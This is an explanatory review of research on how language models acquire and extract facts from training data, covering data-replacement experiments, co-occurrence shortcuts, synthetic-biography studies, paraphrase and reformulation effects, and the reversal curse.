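The researchers looked for facts that the model had just learned, meaning that it got them wrong at every earlier checkpoint and then kept getting them right up to a much later one. They replaced the documents that named both a fact's subject and its object with unrelated documents from the next batch, rather than deleting them, so that the model trained for the same number of steps. They repeated each run five times because even identical data gave slightly different models, a difference they attribute to noise from spreading the work over many processors.

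Replacing these documents lowered accuracy on the chosen facts but hardly changed accuracy on other facts. Accuracy on the chosen facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common object for the relation. Documents in the latest batch that name both entities therefore help a model learn a fact, but don't account for all of the learning. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that named either entity, the models did not learn the facts at all. This required replacing 17% to 44% of the batch, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when they replaced only documents naming both.

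The researchers also made the opposite change. They took facts that the model would learn in the next batch and moved the documents naming both entities into the current batch. Accuracy on these facts rose but stayed below 100%, even though the original model got all of them right one checkpoint later.

Earlier batches probably explain much of the remainder. A fact counts as learned when the correct object ranks above the alternatives, and by then the model may have seen the fact many times. Editing the last batch leaves those earlier exposures in place. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that a model may connect two entities through a chain of documents, none of which names both. They could not separate these explanations because they did not edit the data from the start of training. They also made all their edits in the first few thousand steps, when the models were learning fastest.

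Many exam questions don't have a clear subject and object to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues found relevant documents with two other search methods. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question, and DPR uses a neural network to compare meanings. On newly learned questions from SciQ, a set of school science questions, the smaller model scored 90% when retrained on the original text, 48% after they replaced the top BM25 documents, and 59% after they replaced the top DPR documents, against a baseline of 25%. On MMLU, a broader set of exam questions, the same model's score fell less, from 90% to 76% with BM25 and 86% with DPR. Replacing the BM25 documents lowered the score more in all six combinations of model and question set. Word overlap seems to be a fairly good way to find the text a model learns from, but it clearly misses some of it.

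### When a frequent associate beats the right answer

A model can give wrong answers when it relies on generic association, a shortcut that ignores the relation in the question. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but text about him mentions Chicago more often, so a model using this shortcut would answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how much such shortcuts affect a model's answers without retraining it for each test. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, an older design that fills in a blanked-out word using the text on both sides. They considered three statistics of the training text:

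- **Exact match:** whether the complete sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of France", appears in the text.
- **Pattern and object:** which object appears most often with the phrase "is the capital of", whatever the subject.
- **Subject and object:** which object appears most often in the same sentence as "Paris", whatever the phrase.

They began by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In their graph, the facts of the world determine how often a subject and object appear together. The facts, the co-occurrence counts and the available phrasings then determine which sentences people write. Those sentences form the training text, the text shapes the model, and the model and the question together produce the answer. The graph shows which variables might affect both the statistic and the answer. These are called confounders, and the researchers adjusted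 for them with a standard formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), with the sum over all values z

Here do(X) means setting X to a chosen value rather than observing it, Y is the outcome, and Z is the confounder. To estimate the effect of being the object that appears most often with a subject, the study compared that object with the second most frequent one for the same subject and phrase, and adjusted for the number of sentences in which each subject-object pair appears.

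In a hypothetical example, a fifth of all pairs appear together often. The model predicts the top partner 60% of the time and the runner-up 40% of the time among these pairs, compared with 25% and 15% among the rarer pairs. The adjusted effect is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 percentage points. If 30% of the top partners but only 10% of the runners-up belong to the frequent group, a plain comparison of averages overstates the effect as 18 points.

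For the subject-and-object test, the researchers also wrote phrases for which the object that usually appears with the subject is likely to be wrong. For example, they gave a model "Paris is not the capital of" and allowed only objects of the capital relation as answers. The model completed the phrase with "France", which appears with Paris in 31,535 sentences of the training text, compared with 3,042 for Germany.

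The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base (mean) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

BERT-base was thus 18.5 points more likely to predict an object because it was the subject's most frequent partner rather than the second most frequent. The researchers calculated that a model that always answered correctly would score 0.2 on this measure, so the effect does not arise simply because the most frequent partner is often the right answer. RoBERTa relied more on the phrase than on the subject. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may be because, unlike the other models, it was not also trained to judge how pairs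 of sentences fit together.

The subject-and-object effect differed greatly between relations, which the averages don't show. Across the 25 retrained models, it was about 58 points for capitals and for manufacturers, but only 2 points for places of birth. The Obama example, though a good illustration, comes from a relation where this shortcut had little influence on average.

These estimates assume that the graph is correct. If a factor missing from the graph affects both co-occurrence and the answer, the adjustment won't remove the resulting bias, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test for this. The models are also old and small by current standards.

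The results of Oji and colleagues suggest that association still matters in a newer type of model. Their model trained without Persian mentions of the subjects scored 52% in English when the wrong options were chosen to be similar, and 67% when they were drawn at random from the objects of the same relation. With random options, a Persian name is often enough to pick out the only Iranian city on the list. Part of the rise in accuracy with document counts may therefore come from a stronger association between two names rather than better knowledge of how they are related. Trivia questions can't easily separate the two, because the right answer is often also the name that appears most often with the subject.

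### Adjusting a fact's frequency during training

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tried to measure how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact by adjusting how often the facts appeared in training based on the model's progress. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens and ran nine other experiments in the same training run to save money. In short test runs, they found no sign that the experiments affected one another.

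The researchers took four texts about invented entities, had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each one 10,000 times, and wrote four questions per text that a model would be unlikely to answer correctly without having seen the text. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answers and compared it with a target that rose in a straight line from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end. If the probability was more than 5% below the target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps, and if it was more than 5% above, the program halved the number.

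Halfway through training, for example, the target was 0.04. If the measured probability was 0.03 and the last interval contained 200 paraphrases, the next would contain 400. Early in the run, the doubling caused spikes, so the researchers capped each change at 256 texts after step 19,000 and at 64 after step 59,000.

The final probability was 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. A model that gets three out of four wrong does not know the facts reliably, though Bordt and Pawelczyk call this successful acquisition. If they measured accuracy on the same sixteen questions, 25% is only four correct answers.

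They don't report how many exposures each text had. The program inserted 26 million tokens in total, or about 6.5 million per text, which is 0.003% of the training data. If a paraphrase averaged 200 tokens, each text would have had about 32,500 exposures; at 400 tokens, about 16,000. The largest BLOOM model also answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when only about ten documents named both entities. But that model has over a hundred times as many parameters, and some trivia answers are easy to guess.

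The figure may also be higher than the minimum needed. To make the probability rise slowly and steadily, the program inserted paraphrases throughout the run, including early ones that the model may have forgotten by the end. Bordt and Pawelczyk also note that paraphrases from a small model may be less informative than text written by people.

The number probably depends on what the model already knows about the entity. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes further training models on documents with updated facts. An entity's frequency in the original training data was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about it. The models' knowledge of common entities improved for a few passes through the documents and then declined. Their knowledge of rare entities barely improved, and they never learned some of the facts about them. The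 researchers did not change the entities' original frequencies, so this is again only a correlation. If the effect is causal, the model not only sees fewer mentions of rare entities but also learns less from each one.

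## Stored but not extractable facts in models trained on invented biographies

Researchers who edit a real corpus can't be sure they have found every passage that states a fact. Training a model only on text about invented people avoids this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used this method in *Physics of Language Models* to test whether a model that has memorised a text can also answer questions about it.

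### A hundred thousand people who never existed

Allen-Zhu and Li generated 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program drew the first five attributes randomly and independently, so a person's birth city gives no hint about her university. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out that this separates recall from reasoning, because a model can't work out one such fact from the others. The employer's city is an exception, since every Meta employee works in Menlo Park. A model also gains little by guessing, since a random guess at one of the 200 birth cities is right 0.5% of the time, and always answering "New York" for the employer's city is right 13.7% of the time.

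For each attribute, the program chose a sentence from about 50 templates. The table shows two of the possible wordings for one invented person.

| Attribute | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | Anya Briar Forger came into this world on October 2, 1996. |
| Birth city | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | She originated from Princeton, NJ. |
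| University | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | She pursued advanced coursework at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. |
| Major | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | She dedicated her studies to Communications. |
| Employer | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | She developed her career at Meta Platforms. |
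| Employer's city | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | She gained work experience in Menlo Park, CA. |

In the simplest version of the data, each person has one biography, with one wording for each attribute. The sentences always follow the order shown, and the name appears only at the start. Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the data by writing several differently worded biographies per person, shuffling the sentences, and replacing every pronoun with the person's full name. A shuffled biography might begin with Anya's birth city and end with her birth date.

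They also had the language model Llama write a more natural biography of about 50 words for each person. These biographies vary the order of the attributes and add invented details, such as hobbies.

### From reciting to answering

The main experiment has three steps:

- Pretrain a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies of all 100,000 people, starting from random parameters, until it predicts well over 99% of the attribute tokens correctly.
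- Fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a more specific kind of text, using questions and answers about half of the people. One question is "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
- Ask the same six questions about the other half and count only answers that match exactly.

The model has memorised the biographies of the people in the test but has not been trained on any questions about them. It has been trained on many questions of the same kind about other people, so it can't fail just because the format is new.

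Pretraining lasted 80,000 steps of about 49,000 tokens each, whichever version of the biographies was used. A biography averages 73 tokens, so each person came up about 540 times. These could be 540 repetitions of one biography, or about 108 repetitions of each of five biographies. The experiment therefore changes the variety of the text while keeping the number of exposures nearly constant, which is very hard to do with real text.

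| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Repeating the full name in every sentence also improved accuracy. Accuracy was 10.0% with a single Llama-written biography per person, so the low scores aren't limited to biographies written from templates.

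The order of the sentences mattered more than their wording. Accuracy reached 70% with only one template per fact when the sentences appeared in five different orders. Shuffling helps only when the same person appears in more than one order. With a single biography per person, random order was slightly worse than the standard order. The 70% result conflicts with the summary of the biography experiments in *Facts in Stats* (2025), one of several later studies of which kinds of variety help, which says that recall after fine-tuning requires several templates per fact.

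### When accuracy is close to zero

Average accuracy was 9.7% with one standard-order biography per person. It was 33% for birth dates, which implies an average of about 5% for the other five attributes. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result in claiming that a model may memorise facts and still have "0% accuracy, regardless of subsequent instruction fine-tuning".

The claim also applies only when the model starts from random parameters, is pretrained only on biographies, with one per person, and is trained on questions only afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li tried to get a better result under these conditions by training a larger model, with 682 million parameters, or nearly 7,000 per person, and showing it each biography about 1,350 times. They fine-tuned all the parameters with various settings, and also tried LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions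 to them. The fine-tuned models answered almost every question about the people used in fine-tuning, but still did badly on questions about the others.

Fine-tuning with LoRA gave slightly better results than fine-tuning all the parameters. Because LoRA leaves most of the model unchanged, this makes it unlikely that fine-tuning simply erased what the model had memorised. The model seems to store the facts in a form it can't use to answer the questions.

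### Finding the point where a fact becomes readable

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the stored facts with probes, which are small classifiers that predict something, such as a person's employer, from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They froze the pretrained model, apart from a small adjustment to the layer that turns tokens into numbers. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the information must be present in an easily readable form.

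In the position probe, the model reads a biography and the classifier makes its predictions at six points, each just before one of the attributes. At the first point in Anya's standard biography, the model has read only "Anya Briar Forger was born on", and the classifier has to predict her birth month, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The probe shows how much of the biography the model must read before the classifier can predict each fact.

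For models trained on one standard-order biography per person, the classifier identified the employer correctly about 2% of the time at the earlier points and 99.5% of the time just before the company's name. For models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, its accuracy was nearly 100% for each of the six attributes at the first point, before the text had stated any of them.

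The name probe gives the model only a person's full name. Its accuracy closely followed question-answering accuracy across versions of the training text. When a classifier could read the attributes from the name, fine-tuning could teach the model to answer questions about them.

### Why a name is not enough

This happens because training rewards the model for predicting the correct next token, whichever cues it uses. Before it predicts "Meta Platforms" in Anya's standard biography, it has read her name, birth date, birth city, university and major, and it can use any of these as cues.

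Anya's name identifies her, but so do other parts of the text. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so more than 99% of people have a unique combination. The model can always predict Anya's employer correctly in her biography by learning that a person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works at Meta. The specific wording provides further clues. The training doesn't favour the name over these cues, and the position probe suggests that the model relies on the whole combination.

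A question about Anya's employer contains her name but not her birth date, birth city, university or major. The model learned to produce "Meta Platforms" from those details, so it can't answer the question even though it can recite the biography. Fine-tuning on questions about other people doesn't teach the model to link Anya's name to Meta, because none of those questions mention her.

This also explains why the model did best on birth dates. In the standard order, the birth date comes straight after the name, so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

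Shuffling makes the other cues unreliable. Anya's employer may come after her birth date in one version and before it in another. When it comes first, only her name and a few words such as "had a professional role at" precede it. Her name is the only cue that identifies her in every version. With five random orders, a given fact comes first at least once for only about 60% of people, but the model answered 96.6% of the questions correctly. It must therefore have learned to use names even for many facts that always followed other attributes in training.

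Allen-Zhu and Li tested the explanation by shuffling the sentences in pairs. The birth date always came somewhere before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before its city, while the order of the three pairs varied. The probe predicted the second fact in each pair much better once the text had given the first. More varied biographies weakened this dependence but did not remove it. In the question test, models were least accurate on the employer's city. The employer fully determines this city, so a model can learn which city goes with each company without connecting the city to the person.

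Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a BERT-type model, and it did well only on birth dates and majors, even though such models depend less on order. It had learned to fill in a missing word from closely related nearby words. If the text shows "WA", for example, the model can guess "Bellevue" without using the person's name. A month, day and year don't predict one another, and many majors are a single word, so for these attributes the model had to rely on the name.

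The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. The researchers controlled the training text, so the effect of variety on accuracy is causal. The probes show that variety also changes where a fact becomes readable, and that this change accompanies the change in accuracy. They don't prove that the model uses the information the classifier detects, although the paired-sentence test makes a coincidence less likely.

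### Mixing questions into pretraining

A model can learn to answer far more questions correctly if it sees questions from the start. In what Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training, the model trains on everyone's biographies together with questions and answers about half of the people. With one standard-order biography per person, it then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, compared with 9.7% when the questions came only after pretraining. With Llama-written biographies, mixed training gave 77.7%. Adding variety to the biographies made little further difference.

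Questions made up 80% of the training tokens in these runs. If the run had the usual 80,000 steps, the large improvement came even though the model saw each biography only about 108 times, a fifth as often as in ordinary pretraining.

Allen-Zhu and Li followed the model's progress and found that it learned the facts about the first half of the people from their questions, then connected these facts to those people's biographies. They compare this to studying to pass a test. A question identifies a person only by name, so the model must attach facts to names from the start, and it seems to do the same for people who appear only in biographies. Consistent with this, a higher share of questions gave better results, particularly when the biographies had little variety.

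Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with larger models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining (Llama 3.2, Pythia and Qwen 3, with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each model on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about 5,000 of them. Accuracy on questions about the other 5,000 was more than 38 percentage points higher when the two kinds of text were mixed than when the biographies came first and the questions second. With both methods, the models stored the biographies and learned to answer the questions they had practised.

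Zhang and colleagues then compared how the Llama model represented the same fact when reading a biography and when reading a question. For a person's occupation, the two representations were similar enough for recall to succeed in 76% of cases after mixed training, but only 20% after two-stage training. They attribute this difference to the direction in which each text pushes the model's internal representation. During mixed training, a biography and a question about the same fact pushed it in nearly the same direction. The directions agreed less during two-stage training, and the model ended up with separate representations for reciting and answering.

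Zhang and colleagues also gave the models shortened biographies. In one version, the text contained only a name and the start of the relevant sentence, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". A classifier reading the mixed-trained Llama model kept 81.6% of the accuracy it had with the full preceding text, compared with 47.8% for the model trained in two stages. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which a model trained on uniform text depends on the rest of the biography. But text that included the words stating the relation gave much better results than the name alone, so a fact may be attached to the combination of name and relation rather than to the name by itself.

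### How text about some people helps with others

In real text, famous people have many differently written biographies and most people have one at best. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000 people, called the minority group, had one shuffled biography each. The researchers pretrained a model on both groups, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only, and tested it on the minority group.

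Accuracy on the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. With Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Switching the fine-tuning questions to half of the minority made little difference, so the improvement came from the celebrities' biographies in pretraining. Probes could also read the minority's attributes earlier in the text than before.

A likely reason is that a model uses the same parameters for everyone. Training on the celebrities' biographies teaches it to attach facts to names, and it then processes other biographies in the same way. More exposures can't explain the result, because the minority's biographies made up only a sixth of the combined set. In a training run of the usual length, each would have come up about 90 times instead of 540.

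The extra text has to resemble the minority's biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities' biographies with Wikipedia articles and books, the model's English improved but it still struggled with questions about the minority. Smaller differences in format also weakened the benefit, as when the minority's biographies kept their sentences in a fixed order while the celebrities' were shuffled, or when only the minority's biographies repeated the full name in every sentence.

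These results suggest that a fact may not need many wordings of its own. A model may be better able to recall facts from an obscure footballer's one short profile if it has also seen thousands of profiles of better-known footballers. Those profiles would probably help less with a fact that appears only in an unusual format, such as a parish register. Variety in related text could also help explain why accuracy in real models depends on more than how often each fact appears.

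### Facts learned from a single wording

Other experiments show that a model can learn an extractable fact from a single wording. In 2020, Heinzerling and Inui trained RoBERTa, a pretrained BERT-type model, to memorise 100,000 birthplaces in the form "[person] was born in [place]". They added 100,000 places of death so that the model could not rely on a generic association between person and place. The model memorised 98% of the statements.

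Without further training, the model correctly completed only 20% of statements of the form "S is from O" and 32% of those phrased as questions. Accuracy on the least similar wordings was 3% to 13%. Fine-tuning on 5 to 50 examples of a new wording was enough for the more similar ones, and 500 examples raised accuracy on even the hardest to 90%. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, had little success when they fine-tuned on questions about 50,000 people.

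Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a similar result with eight newer models. They made the models memorise pairs of subjects and objects joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned the models on a small set of ordinary prompts. When given these prompts, the models could then recall facts they had memorised by rote.

These models may have succeeded for two reasons. They were already pretrained, so they may have known that "was born in" and "is from" express related things. Heinzerling and Inui found that a model without pretraining did much worse, reaching only 1% to 4% on the least similar wordings even after 500 examples. But the facts they used concern real people, so the pretrained model may also have already known some of the answers.

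The other reason is that the memorised statements were short. In "S was born in O", the name is the only cue that identifies the person, so the model has to attach the fact to it. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this matters, because their models had also been pretrained but still had trouble extracting facts after learning full biographies in two stages. If so, the main danger is text in which a fact always follows the same other details, and a single wording is less harmful when it places the fact close to the name.

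In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) analyze extraction theoretically in a very simplified model. They show that fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact, but it does have to cover enough of the relations and templates through which the model stored the facts. Extraction improves when facts appear more often in pretraining and when fine-tuning covers more templates. It becomes harder as the total number of templates grows, which suggests that variety may also hurt extraction if the fine-tuning questions are too narrow.

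### How far the biography results apply

Allen-Zhu and Li's models are tiny by current standards. The two researchers report similar results with 20 million invented people, from a follow-up on how much models can store, and the replication by Zhang and colleagues extends to 4 billion parameters. The largest current models have hundreds of times more parameters and train on text that describes people's lives in many forms. The celebrity experiment suggests that such models should be better at extracting a fact from a single biography than a model that has seen only uniform text. Direct tests are needed to show whether the phrasing of a rare fact still affects how well they can extract it.

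The test of extraction is also fairly narrow, because each attribute has only one question, worded the same way in fine-tuning and in the test. A score of 96.6% therefore means that the model could answer familiar questions about people left out of fine-tuning. It might do worse on differently worded questions.

The number of exposures is unrealistic too. A model trained on the same biography 540 times will store it, which let Allen-Zhu and Li study extraction separately. But a rare fact in real training data may appear only once or twice, and the model may never store it. The experiments show that variety can matter greatly once a fact is stored, but not how many exposures a model needs to store it, or whether five different sentences would be enough.

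## Which kinds of variety make a fact usable

Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and sentence order of short biographies. Other researchers have since varied the text around a fact, the viewpoint from which a document explains it, the order of the two entities in a sentence, and the language. These kinds of variety are not interchangeable, so a model that has seen thirty wordings of a fact may still fail a question that asks about it in the reverse direction.

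### Wording and context

*Facts in Stats* uses an artificial language small enough for the researchers to control everything in it. A fact is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, which we can think of as a name and a birthplace. Each training text contains one fact and 48 filler tokens. A template sets the positions of the source and target, and the probability that each filler token follows the one before it. There are 100 facts and ten templates.

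The researchers varied the number of templates each fact appeared in from one to nine, while keeping the number of exposures roughly constant. They then gave the model the first half of a text, including the source, and checked whether it produced the right target in the second half. The main test paired facts with templates that the model had seen only with other facts.

With familiar pairings, every model eventually reached perfect accuracy. With new pairings, the results depended on how the templates differed:

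- When only the positions differed, models that had seen each fact in one or two templates failed, and longer training did not help.
- When only the filler differed, low diversity slightly delayed learning but did not prevent it. The researchers suggest that the fixed positions gave the model a strong cue, so it depended less on the surrounding text.
- When both differed, models failed at low diversity and learned slowly at high diversity.

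This fits the biography experiments, where reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. But more variety can also slow learning. After 3,000 training steps, models with an intermediate number of templates per fact did best on new pairings, and models with the most templates overtook them only later. If real text works the same way, the best number of wordings for a fact depends on how long the model trains on it.

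To find out where the failure arises, the researchers transplanted parts of a model trained with nine templates per fact into other models, froze those parts, and trained the rest with one template per fact. Two of these parts were the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final list of numbers into a score for each possible next token. With only the embedding layer transplanted, the model learned where to place a fact and how to continue the filler, but it still gave the wrong targets. Transplanting only the unembedding layer did not help with the facts either. With both transplanted, the model recalled facts much better in new templates, even though its own training data showed each fact in only one.

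In another test, the researchers retrained only the unembedding layer of the high-diversity model on the one-template data, and accuracy was perfect. Retraining the same layer of a low-diversity model on varied data barely improved accuracy. Text with little variety therefore contains enough information to learn the facts, but training on it leads the model to represent each fact together with its context. The models had only four layers and the filler had only three different tokens, so the experiments can't show how many wordings a real fact needs.

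### Repeating a statement or varying it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can both state a new fact and reason with it. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. In repeated training, the model saw the same statement over and over in two formats. In varied training, it saw 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

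The researchers then asked five types of new questions. Recall and paraphrase questions ask for the fact itself. Application questions require the model to use the fact, for example to explain how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. Composition questions combine the fact with other knowledge, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Counterfactual questions ask how the metal differs from ordinary metals.

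A language model marked each answer by two standards. Strict marking requires the conclusion that the question asks for, while lenient marking also accepts an answer that only states the relevant fact. If the tested model responds to the liquid nitrogen question by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes lenient marking but fails strict marking, because the answer doesn't say that the container would melt.

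Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict scores after repeated training, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. The models trained on repeated statements did worse mainly on application, composition and counterfactual questions. Extending repeated training from 24 to 192 steps did not consistently improve these scores.

Varied training might have an unfair advantage because some of its examples resemble the test questions. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained a model on 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it directly. The gap between the two scores was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 for repeated training of the same length, so most of the benefit seems to come from the variety itself.

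Variety also affected how well the models kept earlier facts. The researchers taught a model twenty facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1% when they taught every fact with repeated statements and 46% when they used varied examples. In another experiment, they taught one fact and then ten others, changing the method for the first fact separately from the method for the other ten.

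| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated | Ten later facts: varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures are strict accuracy on the first fact. How the model learned that fact made no clear difference to accuracy, but repeated training on later facts greatly reduced it. The models had not necessarily lost what they had learned. For facts from repeated training on which the model failed every question, its log probability for the original statement kept a median of 69% of the increase from training. When asked about these facts, the model often answered with the fact it had learned most recently.

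O'Neill and colleagues warn that repeating one sentence changes the parameters more than the same number of steps on varied examples. The better retention with varied training may therefore be partly due to smaller parameter changes. Twenty rounds of varied training still lowered the model's average score on a set of unrelated tasks from 81% to 62%.

### The same material from another viewpoint

A paraphrase changes the words of a text but keeps its viewpoint. A reformulation presents the same knowledge in another way, as a textbook or blog might do for a research paper. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 36 documents (computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports) that were too recent to be in OLMo 2's training data.

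One of the papers introduces a method for training language models on people's preferences. Its reformulations, which the researchers call auxiliary views, include a blog post that explains the method with little mathematics, a reply to a student confused about why a difficult term cancels out of the equations, and a textbook chapter that derives the result. The paraphrases instead follow the original paragraph by paragraph.

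Lee and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models for 100 more steps, adding text about the documents to every batch. All versions contained the same number of tokens about the documents, so versions with reformulations repeated the original and its paraphrases less often. The factual questions came from individual sentences in the originals, while the inference questions required the model to work out something the text did not state. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model in a run that closely followed the original pretraining setup.

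| Text added to each batch | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the extra training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and reformulations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Reformulations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Explanations unsurprisingly helped with inference, but they also helped with facts taken almost directly from the original, even when the model never saw the original during this training. The best version still got more than half of the factual questions wrong after 100 steps.

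Reformulations alone were less useful when the model had to complete a factual sentence rather than choose an answer. The model gave the correct ending the highest probability when it was trained on reformulations together with the original and its paraphrases. Reformulations alone led to a lower probability than the original alone. But on sentences that required inference, reformulations alone did best in the same run. Training on the original document still helps when a model must reproduce the document's exact terms.

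The reformulations' advantage over paraphrases probably doesn't come from containing the answers more often, since the exact answer phrase appeared in them for only 33% of factual questions, compared with 60% for a larger set of paraphrases. It also seems unlikely to come from knowledge added by the language model that wrote them. Lee and colleagues tried eleven different writer models, and the trained model scored between 38.5% and 40.5% on factual questions with every one, against 37.7% with paraphrases. Larger writer models did not give better results. Scores did rise with the amount of text a writer model produced, but a larger supply of distinct text can't explain the advantage, because the main set of reformulations averaged about 46,000 tokens per document, while an original and its nine paraphrases came to about 61,000.

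The benefit grew with model size, from little at 1 billion parameters to the most at 32 billion, the largest size tested. Adding reformulations worsened results on factual tests about the medical reports, but in five models from other families it raised factual accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points compared with paraphrases alone.

Paraphrasing helped mainly when batches were small. With 64 sequences per batch, the model improved on inference questions for about 20 exposures to the original text, then got sharply worse as it overfitted to that exact text. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. With 256 sequences per batch, training on the original alone worked nearly as well for inference, and it worked better for facts in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Lee and colleagues think this is because a larger batch contains more general text, which also prevents overfitting,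 so paraphrases add less.

They use this to explain a conflict in earlier results. Allen-Zhu and Li found large gains from varied biographies with 96 sequences per batch, whereas Chang and colleagues reported in 2024 that paraphrasing made factual learning worse with 2,048 per batch. Batch size may explain only part of the conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained only on biographies, and much of their gain came from changing the order of the facts. Lee and colleagues paraphrased paragraph by paragraph, which left that order largely intact.

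The usual advice to paraphrase is therefore most convincing for fine-tuning on a few documents in small batches. O'Neill and colleagues, who found a large benefit from varied examples, used a batch size of one. In pretraining, where batches are much larger, the same tokens are probably better used to explain the material in new ways.

### Direction

Rewording a fact does not help a model answer a reversed question if every version names the entities in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. The name came before the description for 30 people, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of" followed by a film title, and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

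| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description that had followed a name in training, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. They had included facts about other people in both orders, hoping the model would learn that such statements can be reversed, but this didn't help. In the biography experiments, by contrast, varied text about some people made facts about others much easier to extract.

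Next-token prediction explains the failure, because the sentence "A is B" directly trains only the prediction of B from A (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could still infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

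Even then, the model may store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined training methods that hide parts of a text and make the model fill them in. These methods enabled the model to answer a reverse question only when they made it predict the entity that the question asks for. The model's internal representations also suggested that it stored the two directions separately.

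Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs. The test was generous, since one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. The gap has narrowed in newer models. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 scores 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions, and they find that reverse questions are no harder in multiple-choice form.

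The real-world results could reflect how often each direction appears in the training text, since people write about Tom Cruise's mother mostly in texts about Tom Cruise. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem's persistence to Zipf's law. Even in an enormous corpus, a fact that appears only a few times may appear in only one direction.

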